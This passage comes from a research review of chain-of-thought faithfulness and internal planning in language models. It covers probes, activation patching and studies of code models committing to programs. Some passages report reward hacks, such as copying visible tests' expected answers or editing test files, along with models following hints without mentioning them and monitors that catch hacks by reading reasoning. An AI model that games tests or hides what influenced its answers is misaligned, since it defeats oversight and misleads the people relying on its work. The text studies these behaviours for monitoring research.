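of the correct answers, assuming that adding it doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis by other means. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the minimum is 20%. In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence.

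Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need written steps for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another fact affects the answer without needing any. They expect reasoning to be informative about an influence on the answer when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it.

A contest problem may take thousands of tokens to solve, but copying the visible tests' expected answers into a program takes almost no reasoning. The model therefore doesn't need to write more about this shortcut when the problem is harder, though it may be more likely to take it. A shortcut that involves finding a test file, working out how it runs and choosing an edit is more likely to show up in the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues report that *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that monitors reliably caught frontier models' reward hacks on coding tasks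 by reading their reasoning, possibly because those hacks required steps like these.

It may also explain a result that seems to contradict the benefit of difficulty. METR and Dhoot made the hints harder to use, but Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, made the questions harder and found that reasoning revealed less about the influence of hints. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that can't work out the answer may fall back on the hint without saying so.

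### What the reward teaches

Differences in training may explain the rest. A reward that depends only on the answer is the same whether or not the reasoning mentions the shortcut. Biddulph and Carroll argue in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) that when a shortcut needs no reasoning, whether a model mentions it depends on the model's tendencies. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen whichever tendency the model started with.

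Turpin and colleagues changed that starting habit by fine-tuning their model, before reinforcement learning, on reasoning that another model had edited to acknowledge the influence of hints. On types of hint that weren't in the fine-tuning data, the share of hint-influenced answers that mentioned the hint rose from 8% to 43%. It then rose to 94% during reinforcement learning, although the model wasn't rewarded for mentioning hints. Perhaps the model followed hints more reliably when it wrote about them first, so the reward reinforced reasoning that mentioned them. The model still followed nearly every hint, but only 6% of its responses followed a hint without mentioning it.

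Reinforcement learning can make reasoning more informative even without such preparation. Xiong and colleagues trained two small reasoning models with rewards for accuracy and format only. They scored the reasoning by multiplying the share of influenced answers that a monitor caught by the share of other answers it correctly cleared. These scores are averages over science, general-knowledge and multiple-choice coding questions:

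| Training problems | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types, including science | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Unlike these rewards, the reward in the experiment by Turpin and colleagues favoured following the hints, which may be why mentions rose so little there. The reward in the code repair experiment also favoured the shortcut.

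To separate the effects of difficulty and reward in coding tasks, researchers could repeat the repair experiment with the visible tests' expected answers encoded so that they take several steps to decode. If difficulty determines whether models mention a shortcut, those that still learn to store the answers should write out the decoding in their reasoning, even under the ordinary reward.

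## Has the model settled on a program before it writes its reasoning?

A model sometimes prepares for a later part of its program before writing it, but the causal evidence for this in code is limited to single tokens in one small model. Before a model writes any code, researchers can also predict from its internal state whether the code will pass its tests, but this doesn't show that the model has already chosen the program.

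Editing the written steps can't fully answer this question. If a model has already picked the dictionary solution to the two-number problem by the time it finishes reading the task, its written reasoning may mostly restate that choice. Before the model writes anything, the choice would exist only in its activations, so researchers have to look for it there.

### Reading activations and replacing them

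A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Suppose a model solves 1,000 tasks and uses a dictionary in half of its programs. Researchers record the activations h at the last token of each prompt and label each task by whether the program used a dictionary. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

P(dictionary) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

fits the labels as well as possible, and test the result on new tasks. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

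A high AUC shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In the example, the probe might only detect that the task mentions pairs or counting. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) makes the related point that an outside classifier may recover an answer that the model's own remaining layers can't decode.

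Activation patching, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used on stated steps, can test whether the model uses the information. Suppose the model sorts in one run and uses a dictionary in another. If copying activations from the first run into the second makes the model sort, those activations influenced the choice.

Probing a model's activations and replacing them can give very different results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. At the line break, before the second line began, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations of the largest model in each of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, because they kept taking the rhyme from the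 last word of the first line.

### An early probe of future program states

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. Before each program, the model saw five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

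The training text never showed the robot's state partway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes to read it anyway, in the form of the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. These are average accuracies over the three features:

| State to predict | Best probe | Assuming the current state never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 82.3% | 100% |
| One command later | 79.2% | 83.9% |
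| Two commands later | 77.3% | 75.6% |

The probe beat a baseline that assumes the robot's state stays the same, but only when predicting two commands ahead, and only by 1.7 points. The baseline has an advantage because it starts from the true current state, which the probe often gets wrong. But the prompt includes the final grids, so near the end of a program, a probe might predict the robot's state from those even if the model has no plan for the remaining commands.

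It's also possible that the activations only list the commands so far, and that the probe learns to execute them. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example, and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the same activations. If the activations were only a list, the new probes should have done about as well. But the best probe's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.1% for the current state, and from 77.3% to 65.6% for the state two commands ahead. The activations therefore seem to contain information about what the commands do, but the experiment didn't test whether the model uses it.

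### Planning for a single token

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-2B uses a plan as well as whether one is present in its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features. Many features correspond to a recognisable word or idea.

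They count the model as planning if a feature meets two conditions while the model is choosing its next token. The feature must strongly promote a token that the model writes only later. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If suppressing the feature has an effect only immediately before the later token, they call it improvisation.

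One task was to sort a list of school subjects by their marks. The model wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 selects the mark. A feature promoting "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was choosing the comma after `marks`. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

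Another task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. As the model began its first line of code, a feature promoting the word "sort" was active. When that feature was suppressed, the model wrote a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed. This example comes closest to showing the model choosing an algorithm in advance, although it would normally have written "sort" almost immediately.

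A third example is less convincing. The formula for the nth tetrahedral number is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the paper traces a plan for the 2 back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. That word appears to come before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. If so, the model's activations there couldn't contain a plan for this formula, because the model reads from left to right. Suppressing the feature may have disturbed something more general.

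The study covered 60 MBPP tasks that the instruction-tuned model had solved. The method identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left 36 unclassified. In some unclassified cases, the later token was already in the prompt, or suppressing the feature produced nonsense. So the results don't give a reliable estimate of how often the model plans.

The base version of the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral problem, its features promoted both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign made the model write the correct formula. An internal plan can therefore be wrong, just as a written one can. The planning tasks may also have been harder, which would explain the base model's lower score on them without any difference in planning.

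### Does planning grow with scale?

Larger models seem to plan more, though the evidence comes from ordinary language. Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The Python equivalent would be writing `from collections import Counter` at the top of a file because a later line will need `Counter`.

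Among Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing the features for the coming word made "an" less likely. When models had wrongly written "a", amplifying those features made "an" more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models therefore had part of the mechanism for matching the article to the coming word but didn't use it reliably.

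Planning further ahead was rare. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the 14-billion-parameter model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had, so the model mostly wasn't building the line around the rhyme.

In Ma and Rui's experiments, the probe signal at the line break grew with model size in all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. Llama-3.1-70B did not, though it is more than twice as large, so size alone doesn't determine where or how a model plans. Today's best models may plan much further ahead than any of those tested.

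### Predicting whether the code will pass

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether a program written by the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct would pass. The probe read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and reached an AUC of 0.881 on 444 LiveCodeBench problems. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, since longer problems tend to be harder. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842.

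This could mean that the model had already prepared a program. It could also mean that the activations show how hard the problem is for this model but contain no solution.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, separated these possibilities by generating ten programs per problem. They calculated one AUC over all the programs and another that compared only passing and failing programs for the same problem:

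| Model and position of the probe | All programs | Same problem only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, end of prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, end of code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-20b, end of prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b, end of code | 0.864 | 0.781 |

At the end of the prompt, the probes could predict which problems the model tended to solve, but not which of its attempts at a problem would succeed, because every attempt starts from the same prompt and so the same activations. The attempts diverge only when the software picks different tokens at random. The prompt can make one program very likely, but if the model writes a dictionary program on one attempt and a sorting program on the next, it had not settled on a program when it finished reading the prompt.

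For gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the AUC over all programs rose from 0.720 to 0.864 between the two positions. That rise reflects everything the model wrote in between, and Campos and colleagues don't separate the effect of any reasoning from that of the code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses positions that could help separate them, including the first token of the response and the first token of code. But it too predicts correctness, and we can't tell from a rising chance of success when the model chose its algorithm.

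### Can a probe see 25 steps ahead?

A coding agent edits a repository over many steps, so its activations might contain information about programs it will write much later. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs by two open models on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. At each point in a run, they tried to predict four properties of the current program. These are the AUCs at the best layer:

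| Property | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Pro | Qwen3.6-35B, Verified | Qwen3.6-35B, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| It passes the test suite | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| It breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.50. Scores for parsing on Verified were probably low because over 92% of the programs there parsed, which left the probes few failures to learn from.

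Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the same properties up to 50 steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for passing the test suite changed as follows:

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

One paper concludes that agents have a "latent programming horizon" of about 25 steps. A step is any action the agent takes, such as reading a file or running a test. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the next 25 steps often include only one edit or none.

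This makes the result much weaker evidence of planning than it first appears. Each program keeps its label until the next edit, so a probe that detects only the current program's label will often predict the later one correctly. Suppose half of the programs pass, and a program's status is the same 25 steps later in 80% of cases. A probe that detected only the current status, but did so perfectly, would then predict the later status with an AUC of 0.80. Jin and Rinard compared their probes with this kind of no-change prediction, but Silva and colleagues compared theirs only with shuffled labels, which can't rule out that the probes detect only the current status.

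The current-program scores have a similar problem. Three of the four properties are always false before the agent's first edit, because the issue is still unfixed, no failing test has been repaired and no working test has been broken. A probe could therefore beat chance just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. The agent may also have seen test results in its input.

A stricter test would score only cases where the property changes between the current step and the predicted one. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the agent uses the information, and suggest changing the activations to find out.

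### An answer that exists before the reasoning

The closest experiment on commitment before written reasoning uses questions with two possible answers instead of code. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, placed probes just before the chain of thought and predicted the model's final answer. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest, Gemma 2 9B:

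| Type of question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict on questions where reasoning barely changed accuracy and hardest where reasoning helped most. This suggests that the model often had an answer to the easy questions before writing its reasoning, but worked out more of its answers to the logical questions as it wrote.

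Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support the new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. However, the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier commitment. In the one reasoning model they tried, pushing rarely changed the answer.

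A model may still change an answer that a probe can predict almost perfectly. When researchers gave models a chain of thought with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, which were among the questions with the best probe scores. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed far fewer answers in most cases. The models could often reach the same answer without the reasoning, but reasoning that implied a different answer could still change it.

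### What this implies for reasoning about code

A model may make different choices about a program at different times. For the two-number problem, it may favour a dictionary as soon as it has read the task, so a sentence in the trace that proposes one would partly report a choice the model had nearly made. But it might decide whether to store a number before or after the lookup only when it works through [3, 2, 4] in the trace, and that part of the trace would then help to determine the program.

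An early preference also doesn't stop later text from changing the code. In the earlier experiments with borrowed comments, altering one part of a correct solution made weaker models fail more often. The task was the same each time, so any plan they had formed from it didn't prevent the additional failures.

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how committed a model is to a particular program before and after a reasoning trace. Researchers could measure this using tasks that the model solves sometimes with one algorithm and sometimes with another. They could stop the model at the end of the prompt, at several points in the trace and just before the code, and generate many continuations from each point. If 60% of the programs use a dictionary when the model starts from the prompt, and 95% do after two sentences of reasoning, the uncertainty about the algorithm has fallen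 from 0.97 bits to 0.29. This would mean that most of the choice was settled during those two sentences.

If nearly all the programs use a dictionary from the start, this test can't distinguish an early internal choice from reasoning that reaches the same conclusion every time. Patching could help, using two versions of the task that differ only in whether a remark says the user's manager likes dictionaries or sorting. The experimenter runs the dictionary version, keeps the words of its trace fixed, and replaces the activations at the remark with those from the sorting version. If the model now writes a sorting program even though the trace contains reasons to use a dictionary, the remark has influenced the code without going through the written reasoning. If it still writes the dictionary program, either the trace outweighed the remark or the remark had little influence to begin with. Repeating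 the patch without the trace would show which.
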